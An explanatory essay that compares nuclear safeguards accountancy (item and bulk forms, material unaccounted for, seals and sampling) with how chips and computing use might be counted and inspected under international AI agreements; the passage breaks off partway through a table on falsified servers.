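# Counting chips and measuring computing use: item and bulk accountancy for AI hardware

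## Two ways of keeping account: counting items and measuring bulk material

Nuclear inspectors use two methods, item accountancy and bulk accountancy, to check that a state's uranium and plutonium are where the state says they are. In item accountancy, they count separate objects, such as fuel assemblies, check their identity and confirm that nobody has opened or altered them. Bulk accountancy is for liquids, powders and gases, which inspectors can only measure. Every measurement has some error, so the books of a plant that handles these materials never balance exactly. Researchers who study how states could verify agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted parts of this practice, because such agreements would need an account of the specialised chips behind AI systems, the computing those chips do, or both.

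The nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire any, and they accept the agency's checks, or safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The operator of each plant keeps records and takes stock, and the state sends the operators' reports to the agency. The inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), a state must submit its first full report within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, and after that it must report every change in its stocks. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's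 *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Such an account covers only what someone has declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. After Iraq came close to getting a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. The IAEA now also searches for undeclared sites, using tools other than the accounts.

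### Item form and bulk form

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sorts nuclear material by its physical form. Material is in item form when it comes in separate units that can be identified individually. One example is a fuel assembly, which is a bundle of fuel rods that stays together throughout its life in a reactor. A single rod can also be an item. Material is in bulk form when it is loose, like a liquid, gas or powder, or when it comes in many small units that nobody identifies individually.

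An object becomes an item when the accounts give it an identity of its own, so being solid and separate is not enough. The IAEA's example is the fuel pellet, a small solid cylinder of uranium oxide. Pellets could be counted, but a fuel plant handles so many that its accounts do not identify them individually, so they are classed as bulk material, like the powder they came from. Conversely, the powder in a drum is loose, but the IAEA lists the drum itself among its examples of an identifiable unit.

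The same distinction applies to facilities. In an item facility, all the material is in item form, and every item stays intact while it is there. Most reactors are item facilities, and so are stores for reactor fuel, where assemblies arrive whole, stand in racks and leave whole. Inspectors there count the assemblies, check their identities, take some nondestructive measurements, and look for signs that any have been taken apart.

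A bulk handling facility holds, processes or uses material in bulk form. The clearest example is a reprocessing plant, where operators cut up used fuel assemblies and dissolve the fuel in acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. Once the fuel has dissolved, there are no assemblies left to count, and the plutonium is part of the solution in a tank. The operator states how much plutonium there is, and inspectors check that figure with their own measurements.

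Many sites handle both bulk material and items. A fuel plant may take in uranium as powder and send it out as numbered assemblies, so the uranium changes from bulk to item form inside one building. The IAEA can deal with this by splitting the plant into several material balance areas, which are bounded areas for which the operator can determine every transfer in and out and the stock inside. One area might cover the powder and pellets, and another the storage and assembly of finished fuel.

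### The material balance

Both kinds of account rest on the same piece of arithmetic. From time to time, typically once a year, the operator of a material balance area takes stock and compares the result (the physical inventory) with what the records say should be there (the book inventory). The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases since then, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. A positive MUF means the operator found less material than the book inventory, and a negative MUF means the operator found more.

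A store of fresh fuel that began the year with 380 assemblies, received 60 and shipped 40 should have 400 according to its records. If the operator counts 400, MUF is (380 + 60 − 40) − 400 = 0, the only acceptable result. If the count is 399, either someone has made a mistake in the records or an assembly is missing, and the IAEA expects an investigation.

Official accounts run in grams and kilograms of uranium and plutonium, not in assemblies, but in a store this changes very little. Each assembly carries a recorded weight of uranium from the plant that made it. The store can enter that figure when the assembly arrives and again at stocktaking, without measuring anything. If the figure is slightly wrong, it is wrong by the same amount on both sides of the sum and the error cancels. (A reactor is a bit more complicated, because irradiation uses up uranium and creates plutonium. The operator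 works out the change from the reactor's operating data and enters it in the books.)

A theft can go undetected even when MUF is zero. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing real assemblies with dummies, and cases where a state borrows material from another site for the length of an inspection. Because a dummy leaves the count at 400, item accountancy includes checks on what the items are as well as how many there are. For example, used fuel under water gives off a faint blue light called Cerenkov glow, which inspectors can observe through a special viewer to tell real used fuel from an imitation.

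In a tank area that handles plutonium in solution, the operator measures the volume of liquid, draws a sample, has a laboratory find the plutonium concentration, and multiplies volume by concentration. Because the material is measured rather than counted, each of the four terms in the equation has an error. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Term | Plutonium (kg) | Standard deviation of the measurement (kg) |
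|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory (PB) | 50.0 | 0.4 |
| Increases (X) | 200.0 | 1.4 |
| Decreases (Y) | 190.0 | 1.3 |
| Ending inventory (PE) | 58.5 | 0.4 |

The book inventory is 60.0 kg, so MUF is 1.5 kg. Is any plutonium missing? The number alone cannot settle that, since a non-zero MUF is just what one would expect here. The operator and the inspectors have to compare it with σMUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. If the four errors are independent of one another, their squares add:

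σMUF = √(0.4² + 1.4² + 1.3² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.0 kg

Evaluators then draw a band around zero, usually extending two or three times σMUF on either side, which here is 4 kg or 6 kg. A MUF of 1.5 kg is well inside both bands and gives no reason to think that material is missing. A MUF of 7 kg would be outside both, and the IAEA would call it statistically significant. If the errors follow a normal distribution and no material is missing, the MUF will fall inside the two-sigma band about 95% of the time and the three-sigma band about 99.7% of the time. The wider band causes fewer false alarms but makes a theft more likely to go undetected.

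Suppose someone takes 3 kg from the tank and the operator measures the rest truthfully. On average, MUF will be 3 kg, which is still inside the narrower band. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF, and it requires no forged records. According to the IAEA's handbook, MUF does not in itself indicate that diversion has occurred, but it does provide an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion.

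The problem grows with the size of the plant. In the example, σMUF is about 1% of the 200 kg that came in, and the IAEA expects the same relative uncertainty when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance. (It expects 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 25% for a separate waste store.) If every quantity in the table were ten times larger and the percentage errors stayed the same, σMUF would be 20 kg. That is more than twice the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, which is roughly the amount from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant, faces this problem on an industrial scale.

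Measuring more often averages out random errors but not systematic ones, such as the error from a badly calibrated gauge, which stays the same from one reading to the next. Some of the plutonium also clings to pipes, filters and other equipment, so it isn't in the tank when the operator takes stock. The operator mostly has to estimate this amount from models, with larger uncertainties than an ordinary measurement would have.

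### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Inspectors cannot stand beside every rack and tank all year, so the IAEA backs up its accounts with containment and surveillance. Containment means physical features, such as walls and closed containers, that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means watching, either in person or with cameras and other recording devices. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua.

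A seal in this sense reveals tampering but does not prevent it. Anyone with cutters can get through a wire seal, but the cut will show. The simpler seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise each one by its number and unique markings on its body. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop, often of optical fibre, and logs every opening and closing. When inspectors check a seal, they also have to check the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could cut a hole in the back and leave the seal on the lid intact.

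Seals and cameras help maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If inspectors verified a container in March and its seal is intact in September, they can carry the March result forward without measuring again. This saves a lot of work with bulk material, because a sealed drum of powder needs only one careful measurement, after which inspectors can treat it much like a fuel assembly. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, they can no longer rely on the earlier result and must verify the material itself again, although the failure alone does not show that any material is missing. Where verifying it again would be difficult, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures at once to reduce the chance of losing continuity of knowledge.

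In Iran, continuity broke down on a large scale. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium survived, or where it was. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing. Nearly five months later, in November, Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that Iran had given inspectors no access to the bombed facilities since the strikes. The agency therefore can't currently confirm that its estimate still holds.

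### Chips, accelerator-hours and training runs

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for AI calculations, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Several accelerators usually sit together in a server, which is a computer in a metal case. A data centre links many servers with fast cables so that thousands of accelerators can work on one job. The largest jobs are training runs, in which developers create an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a vast body of data. The same chips can also be used for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users' requests.

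Two common measures of the computing a job has used are accelerator-hours and operations. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator in active use for one hour, so a run that keeps 10,000 accelerators busy for 90 days takes 21.6 million accelerator-hours. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total operations. Converting accelerator-hours to operations requires knowing the chip's theoretical peak speed and the share of that speed the job achieved, called utilisation. If each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the 21.6 million accelerator-hours above amount to about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation and about 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 30%.

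Baker attributes calls for international agreements on AI to fears that it could escalate military conflicts, help terrorists, boost disinformation or cause large accidents. One rule Baker imagines would require an independent safety auditor to approve certain high-risk training runs in advance, with the amount of computing as one possible test of risk. Such a rule is hard to keep without inspection, because states have a reason to cheat first if they suspect their rivals of cheating, and little reason to comply if they expect no one to catch them. Baker concludes that the main foreseeable difficulties of verification could fall to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed, but only after substantial preparation. The most important task would be to develop ways to inspect the hardware without exposing its users' secrets.

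Other proposals go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training while letting existing AI services continue. Its parties would accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage at declared sites, and chips would have to be switched off where inspectors could not get enough assurance. Some nuclear inspection practices would transfer quite directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras to help ensure that nobody tampers with or diverts chips, and IAEA-style checks on a data centre's design to help rule out hidden rooms of undeclared machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors use each chip's unique identifier to confirm that the right chips are present, and count them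 to make sure that none is missing. But even if every chip were present, inspectors would still not know whether the chips had been used to answer users' questions or to train a forbidden model.

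## Whether chips are items and their use is a bulk flow

Where chips are and how they are used are separate questions, so they need separate accounts. The first decision is what unit to record in each. The unit of hardware could be anything from a piece of silicon to a whole rack of servers. Use would normally be recorded in accelerator-hours, which fit the nuclear categories of item and bulk less well than they first seem to.

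### Why computing, and why chips

An inspectorate could in principle keep account of a resource other than computing, since AI developers need several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares computing with data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. It rates each by how specialised it is for large-scale AI and how large its physical footprint is. Inspectors who track a specialised resource can leave unrelated activities alone, and a large footprint makes a resource harder to hide.

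Of the six, only computing, meaning high-end AI chips, does fairly well on both specialisation and physical footprint. Algorithms are about as specialised, but they take up almost no space. Datasets are small too, and developers of much smaller systems use similar ones. Staff fall in the middle because researchers don't spend all their time on AI and many other people could learn the trade. Electricity has a large footprint but is only sometimes specialised, and cooling water is not specialised at all.

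These ratings are judgements, and "relatively specialised" is debatable because data-centre accelerators also run weather models and molecular simulations. The comparison concerns what to keep account of, which is a separate question from what to measure. A national electricity account would reveal little about AI, but an inspector can learn a good deal about how heavily a server's accelerators are being used from a power meter on that server.

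An accounting system for computing could track either chips or the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips. Secret data centres may be hard to find, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which splits one run among several sites. An account that listed only large buildings would miss a group of modest data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, that could together do the work of a large one.

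### Die, chip, board, server or rack

A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A packaged chip holds one or more dies, usually with memory beside them, in a housing with electrical contacts. Packaged chips sit on boards, boards in servers, and servers in racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system announced in 2024, has all five levels: two computing dies in each packaged accelerator, two accelerators on each board, two boards in each server, and 18 servers in the rack. An account-keeper for a site with 1,000 of these racks would have the following options.

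| Unit | Number at the site | Lasting identity | Opening and swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 144,000 | Good, if the maker builds in a unique number or key, but invisible from outside | Nobody can get at it without wrecking the package |
| Packaged chip | 72,000 | Good: electronic identity, plus any marking on the housing | Hard to open; a skilled workshop can move it to another board |
| Board | 36,000 | A serial number, which stays behind if the chip moves | Technicians can replace the whole board |
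| Server | 18,000 | A serial number on the case | Easy to open; the contents change with repairs |
| Rack | 1,000 | A label on a frame | Servers slide out |

Counting smaller units identifies each item more precisely but makes the list longer. Inspectors could identify a die only by querying it electronically, and they would have to trust the response. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes this weakness in chips that report their own location. Such a chip signs its reports with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

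Inspectors could count 1,000 racks in a morning, but the count would be the same even if half the servers were missing. Counting servers would likewise fail to reveal missing boards. A server, like a drum of uranium powder, can be treated as an item only while its seal is intact, and technicians need to open servers far more often than anyone needs to open a drum.

The best unit is probably the packaged chip. It is the smallest thing that a person can handle, identify and use as an accelerator, and taking half of one would be pointless. An agreement would have to define the unit carefully, because even the industry has been inconsistent about what counts as one GPU. In 2025 Nvidia named a planned rack NVL144 after its 144 dies, although it would hold 72 packaged chips, the same number as the NVL72. The company later went back to counting packages. A limit of "100,000 GPUs" could therefore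 allow either 100,000 packaged chips or, if each contains two dies, only 50,000.

If the chip is the unit, inspectors can still handle 72,000 chips in groups rather than one by one. The IAEA lets operators report material in batches, and a batch can be one item or several, as long as a single set of specifications or measurements describes it. The four accelerators in a sealed server could form a batch. If a technician moved one of them to another server, the operator would record a decrease in one batch and a matching increase in another, which the IAEA calls rebatching. The total would not change.

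### When chips turn into bulk

Whether a chip is an item depends on how the accounts record it, not on its physical properties. Chips that the accounts do not identify individually are bulk material, just as fuel pellets are.

The clearest case is the chip factory, which makes wafers with dozens of dies on each, tests the dies and discards the faulty ones. If the plant doesn't number the dies before packaging, it can account for them only in totals. As an invented example, suppose it processes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each and reports that 30% of the dies failed. If the true figure was 29%, the plant has counted 600 working dies as scrap, enough for 300 two-die accelerators. An inspector with no list of dies would have to judge whether a 30% failure rate was plausible, which is much like judging whether a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) is plausible.

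Chips can also become bulk material again later, for instance when a recycler buys a crate of old ones with the labels gone. Others, such as gaming cards, may never be worth listing individually. They sell in huge numbers through ordinary shops, and US export controls already leave many of them out. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes an exemption for chips that fall below a performance limit and were not designed or marketed for data centres.

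Chips are sometimes treated in bulk, even when each has its own number, because there are so many. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, requires companies that want to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under a more lenient licensing policy to have an independent laboratory confirm what the chips can do. The laboratory may test a representative sample of a batch instead of every chip. Sampling makes sense for checking performance, because chips of one model are nearly alike, but it would be a poor way to find out whether three chips had gone missing from a shipment of 10,000.

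Unlabelled chips resemble nuclear bulk material only partly. Two careful counts of a crate of chips will give the same whole number, whereas two careful weighings of plutonium powder will differ slightly. Without labels, the crate's owner cannot tell whether someone has swapped good chips for dead ones, but can regain that ability by testing and numbering the chips. Labelling a tank of dissolved plutonium would not remove the error in measuring its contents.

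### Adding unlike chips together

A plain count gives an ageing accelerator the same weight as the newest one. To get round this, regulators multiply the number of chips of each model by a performance score and add up the results. The score in US export controls is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step combines a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second (a figure that already includes the 2), so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

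The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an earlier score with TPP. Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' briefings, gives the thresholds for the strictest category as a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 in a chip with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, so the second threshold covers small chips with a lot of computing power for their size. The bureau still used TPP in 2026. The January rule on sales to China applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, but it also limits memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory. The added limit is useful because chips with the same TPP can differ in memory bandwidth. The H200, for example, has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but much faster memory.

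Because TPP is an abstract number, analysts often divide it by the H100's score to get "H100-equivalents". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from a Washington think tank, did this for a US rule of January 2025 that would have capped most countries' purchases of AI chips. A cap of 50,000 H100s came to about 21,988 of Nvidia's later B200s, or 13,193 GB300s. (The government never enforced the caps, and it formally withdrew the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).)

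Two sets of chips with the same total score can provide different amounts of computing. The GB300 scores higher than the B200 mainly because it is faster at four-bit arithmetic, and in eight-bit arithmetic the two are roughly level. The regulator would record the same total for 13,193 GB300s as for 21,988 B200s, but in a training run that used eight-bit numbers, the GB300s would provide only about 60% as much computing.

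Nuclear safeguards have their own weighted unit, the effective kilogram. For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. For less enriched uranium and thorium, the IAEA uses small fixed multipliers. One kilogram of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment and 400 kg at 5% (400 × 0.05²) each equal one effective kilogram. The unit helps determine how much attention a site gets. The IAEA classes a site that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram as a facility, while a site below that threshold can count as only a "location outside facilities".

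Operators still report the quantities underlying the effective kilogram: grams of plutonium and, for enriched uranium, both the total weight and the weight of the isotopes that matter most for weapons. An account of chips should likewise list each chip and its model, so that anyone can calculate a weighted total. If the account held only the total, an operator could ship out 50,000 H100s, bring in 13,193 GB300s and report no change. The list also lets regulators recalculate the total when they revise the formula, as they did in 2023.

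In one respect chips are easier to weight than uranium. A 1% error in measuring uranium's enrichment becomes an error of about 2% in effective kilograms, because the formula squares the enrichment. All chips of the same model have the same score, so once the laboratory has confirmed that score, the weighted total is as exact as the count.

### Hours that nobody can store

A TPP total measures how fast a set of chips could work, but not how long they worked. Rules do not always distinguish between the two. The bureau's November 2026 rule concerns data centres abroad that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. But its threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s, with no mention of hours, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison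 Foerster.

There is a fair case that the use of chips is a bulk quantity. Computing runs continuously, and operators can divide it almost as finely as they like, giving one customer a thousand chips for a minute and another a fraction of one chip for a week. An accelerator-hour has no serial number and looks like any other. Inspectors can't go into a data centre and count last month's hours, so they have to rely on logs, power readings and other measurements, all of which can be wrong. *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes a form of compute accounting that sounds much like bulk accountancy. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, a verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a violation.

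The problem is that accelerator-hours, unlike plutonium, cannot be stored. Plutonium left in a tank on Monday is still there on Tuesday, apart from a little radioactive decay, which the operator can calculate. An accelerator-hour that nobody uses is lost, like a night in an empty hotel room.

This changes the material balance. Since no hours are ever in store, the beginning and ending inventories are both zero, and the equation shrinks to:

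Unexplained hours = (accelerators × hours in the period) − declared use − declared idle time

The part in brackets is the ceiling on what the site could have done, and it takes no instruments to find. A site with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, and if the item account is right, that figure is exact. A reprocessing plant has nothing comparable, because it has to measure the plutonium coming in as well as the plutonium going out. For computing, all the doubt lies in the declared use and the declared idle time. (A ceiling on operations is less tidy, because it also depends on each chip's peak speed and on utilisation.)

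Inspectors should be as suspicious of reported idle time as of reported use, because an operator can hide a training run by claiming that the chips were switched off. Inspectors at a reprocessing plant who doubt a reading can often measure the tank again, but accelerator-hours that nobody measured at the time can only be reconstructed from the operator's records, if those records are good enough.

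Slow cheating is possible even though accelerator-hours cannot be stored, because the results of computing can be. A developer can save a half-trained model at the end of each session and resume training the next day. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, hidden use of about 2.5% of the available hours would add up over a year to 21.6 million accelerator-hours, as many as 10,000 chips would deliver in a 90-day training run. The concern about plutonium, that a small, steady loss could be hidden in the measurement error, therefore applies to computing too, although the developer accumulates progress on a model instead of material.

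### The data centre as a reactor

A data centre may be more like a nuclear reactor than a reprocessing plant. Most reactors are item facilities, but they also produce plutonium, and the operator has to calculate the amount because nobody can weigh it inside the fuel. The IAEA expects a reactor's operating records to show the total heat it produced over a period and the location of every fuel element at any time. The operator uses the heat and the known relationship between power generated and plutonium produced to calculate how much plutonium each assembly should contain.

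A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes very roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. A 25-megawatt reactor running at full power for 300 days generates 7,500 megawatt-days of heat and something like 7.5 kg of plutonium, close to one significant quantity. At half power, it would make half as much. The reactor's maximum power multiplied by the days in the period therefore gives an upper limit on plutonium production, just as the number of chips multiplied by hours gives one on computing use. The power record shows how far below that limit the operator stayed.

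Inspectors could check a sealed server much as they check a reactor core. Some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, so the core may be closed when the annual stocktaking is due. Inspectors then rely on the seal that has been on the core since their last check, and examine the fuel itself when the operator next opens the core. They could likewise leave the server running and check its chips when a technician had to open it.

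Unlike reactor operation, computing leaves no material that inspectors can measure later. A reactor's plutonium stays in the numbered fuel assemblies. If the fuel is later reprocessed, the plant measures the plutonium and compares the result with the reactor's figure, which may reveal a false power record years afterwards. But once an operator clears a chip's memory, a chip used for three months on a forbidden training run looks the same as one used for three months to answer users' questions, and the operator can send the finished model out of the building over a network cable.

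Heat is also a better guide to plutonium than accelerator-hours are to training. Physics links a reactor's power to its plutonium production, and the operator cannot change that relationship. The amount of useful computing in an accelerator-hour, however, depends on the software, and its purpose depends entirely on the customer. A data centre running at full power could be providing a permitted service, carrying out a prohibited training run or doing pointless calculations to keep its power readings high.

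### Where each analogy holds

Item accountancy suits packaged chips from the time they are numbered until they are verifiably destroyed. Among hardware, the comparison with bulk material fits only dies that have not yet been numbered and chips that are too cheap or too numerous to list. Weighted totals, which anyone can calculate from the account, should be used as the IAEA uses effective kilograms, to decide which sites and quantities a rule covers.

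Accounts of computing use should follow the reactor's format, with an exact list of hardware and a running record of what the hardware did, but should handle uncertainty as a reprocessing plant does, because declared use, like plutonium in solution, is measured with some error. Inspectors need to know how large that error is before they can say whether a gap in the hours is significant. Neither kind of plant is a model for checking the hours afterwards, since both still hold their plutonium when the inspectors arrive. An inspectorate for computing would have to collect its evidence while the chips were running, or make sure that the operator kept records that inspectors could rely on later.

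## Keeping an account of chips and checking it by inspection

An operator can keep account of chips much as operators of nuclear fuel stores keep account of fuel assemblies, with an opening list, a record of arrivals and departures, and regular stocktaking. Inspectors then check a sample of the chips against the list. Most of this is ordinary warehouse work, but it is hard to compile the first list and to find out whether an object with the right identifying number is really the chip in the records.

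### The opening inventory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version of this account that needs no new technology. Each country reports which of its data centres house AI chips, identifies and counts the chips, and keeps a registry of who owns each one and where it is. Owners update the registry whenever a chip changes hands. Inspectors visit the reported sites and check that a random sample of the expected chips is there.

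The opening inventory needs more care than any later entry, because inspectors cannot detect the loss of a chip that was never listed. Millions of AI chips were already in use in 2024, and *Mechanisms to Verify* found no central record of them, only rough public estimates. An inspectorate would have to start with the operators' declarations and compare the total with the sales records of the few companies that make the chips. Suppose those companies had sold 2,000,000 chips into a country, and its operators declared 1,900,000 in use and 40,000 scrapped. The inspectorate would then need to trace the other 60,000. New chips are easier to account for, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and each chip could enter the account when it leaves the factory.

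The alternative would be to look for data centres and count the chips inside. The narrow supply chain and the spread of distributed training are reasons to start with the chips instead, and there are practical reasons too. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips. Chips that have disappeared are hard to find again because they look like any other computers from a distance. Searching for data centres might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered, but *Mechanisms to Verify* considers it less reliable than tracking chips and recommends doing both.

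Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. One is the physical inventory listing, which a nuclear operator submits after taking stock. It itemises the type, quantity, form and exact location of all the material, and any changes since the last list. Krawec's counterpart is a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which an AI developer or data-centre operator would list all the hardware in use at a site. It would cover chips and the ordinary processors that work alongside them, as well as server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report would go to a central authority in confidence, as states' declarations to the IAEA do.

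Krawec rates the feasibility of this as low for now, because no authority has the power to demand such a report. *Mechanisms to Verify* rates a chip registry as highly feasible within a year, but it assumes that governments already want an agreement. The two ratings are compatible, because the difficulty is in imposing a registry rather than building it.

Krawec's list is longer than a chip account strictly needs. Only the accelerators have to be listed individually, and totals are enough for everything else. Those totals are still useful as a cross-check. For example, an operator that has installed cooling for twice as many chips as it has listed should be able to explain why.

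### Receipts, shipments and the physical count

Each line of the ledger would hold a chip's electronic identity, its model, the server and rack it sits in, its owner, and whether it is installed, in storage or under repair. The totals follow from the lines. Here is an invented year at a site with about 100,000 chips:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening inventory, 1 January | 99,200 |
| Received from manufacturers | + 1,600 |
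| Shipped to other sites | − 640 |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | − 160 |
| Book inventory, 31 December | 100,000 |
| Physical inventory, 31 December | 99,992 |

Every shipment between two sites should produce matching entries in the sender's and receiver's ledgers. If the sender records 640 chips leaving and the receiver records 632 arriving, eight chips are missing or someone has made a mistake.

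Broken chips need particular attention because reporting a chip as scrapped is the easiest way to remove it from the account. An operator could report a working chip as dead and sell it. If 5% of the chips at this site failed each year, there would be about 5,000 failures, or 14 a day, and a few false reports would be hard to notice among them. A failed chip should therefore stay in the ledger until inspectors have seen it destroyed or the manufacturer has confirmed its return.

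For the physical count, the operator stops all chip movements, or at least logs them, and reads the identity of every chip. Software can do most of the reading, since a running server can report its accelerators' serial numbers. The operator then compares the result with the ledger line by line, because comparing only totals would miss a swap of eight listed chips for eight unlisted ones. The comparison gives the number of listed chips that were not found and the number of chips found that were not listed, and the operator has to explain both.

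In the example, the eight missing chips all belong to one server. Perhaps a technician sent it away for repair on 30 December and the operator didn't record the shipment until January. If the repair firm confirms this, the operator corrects the book inventory to 99,992, which balances the account. If nobody finds an explanation, the chips stay on the books as missing.

Inspectors do their own check after they receive the operator's list, and nothing should move in between. During stocktaking, the IAEA uses seals and cameras to make sure it verifies each item only once, and it can "freeze" unverified material until there is time to measure it. Chips need the same precautions because a lorry could carry a few hundred servers from one site to the next overnight. Inspectors could also visit several sites on the same day.

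Someone could also remove chips just after an inspection and return them before the next one. Where this is a concern, *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests cameras on the chips and controls around the perimeter. It also suggests gathering AI chips into a small number of buildings, which would make monitoring cheaper without changing who owns or uses the chips. Chips that are switched off need even less monitoring, because inspectors can seal them.

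### How many servers to check

Suppose the site's 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 servers with eight chips each. At ten minutes per server, one inspector would need more than 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to check them all. Inspectors therefore check a random sample, and they need to know how large it should be.

The size depends on how many false items they want to be able to detect. (A false item is one that is missing, or that is not what the records describe.) If they check *n* servers out of *N*, any particular server has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, and a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. If there are *d* false servers, the chance that all of them escape is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*) multiplied by itself *d* times. The inspectors decide how large a chance of missing everything they can accept, which they call β, and set the two equal:

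(1 − n/N)^d ≈ β

Solving for the sample size gives:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Say the inspectors want to notice if 1,000 chips have gone. That is 125 full servers, or 1% of the site. If they accept a 5% chance of missing all of them, then:

n ≈ 12,500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/125)) ≈ 12,500 × 0.0237 ≈ 296

A check of 296 servers takes one inspector about 50 hours. If all 296 pass, the inspectors have not shown that every server is genuine. They have shown that if 125 or more had been false, they would probably have found at least one. (The formula is an approximation, but it errs on the safe side. The exact chance of missing all 125 is about 4.9%.)

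Catching smaller thefts this way requires checking many more servers. If only 13 servers were false, representing about 100 chips, inspectors would have to check about 2,570 to have the same confidence of finding at least one. If only one were false, they would have to check 11,875, or 95% of the servers at the site.

Whoever drafts the agreement also has to choose whether to define the amount of cheating that inspections should detect as a percentage or a fixed number of chips. In a country with 1,250,000 servers, inspectors would need to sample only about 300 to detect that 1% were false, but that 1% would contain 100,000 chips. To detect the loss of the same 1,000 chips as before, they would have to check about 29,600 servers. A fixed number makes more sense, because how much computing a cheat could do depends on how many chips are missing, not on what share of the country's stock they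 make up.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors choose the servers themselves, at random, and recognise every false server they inspect. A larger sample can make up for a test that misses some false servers, but not for one that misses them all. If the test catches only half of the false servers inspected, the inspectors need twice the sample, or about 592.

### Empty, incomplete and slower servers

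Nuclear inspectors distinguish three kinds of false item by how much is missing. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing, as when a dummy replaces a fuel assembly. In a partial defect, a substantial part is missing. A bias defect is a small shortfall, such as a drum of powder that contains slightly less uranium than declared. The smaller the shortfall, the better the instrument has to be. For partial defects in used fuel, the IAEA has a scanner that can detect when a single fuel pin has been removed from an assembly. For bias defects in uranium, it analyses samples with precise laboratory methods, some of which inspectors can set up on site.

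Servers can be falsified in the same ways. An empty shell would be a gross defect, a server with some of its chips removed would be a partial defect, and a slower chip passed off as a faster one would be a bias defect, at least if the difference in speed is modest. The table shows what each method would require to divert 1,000 chips' worth of computing from the site, and how large a sample inspectors would need to limit the chance of missing the diversion to 5%.

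| Method | Servers the cheat must falsify | Servers to check | What the check must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace whole servers with empty shells | 125 | 296 | Whether there is a working server in the case |
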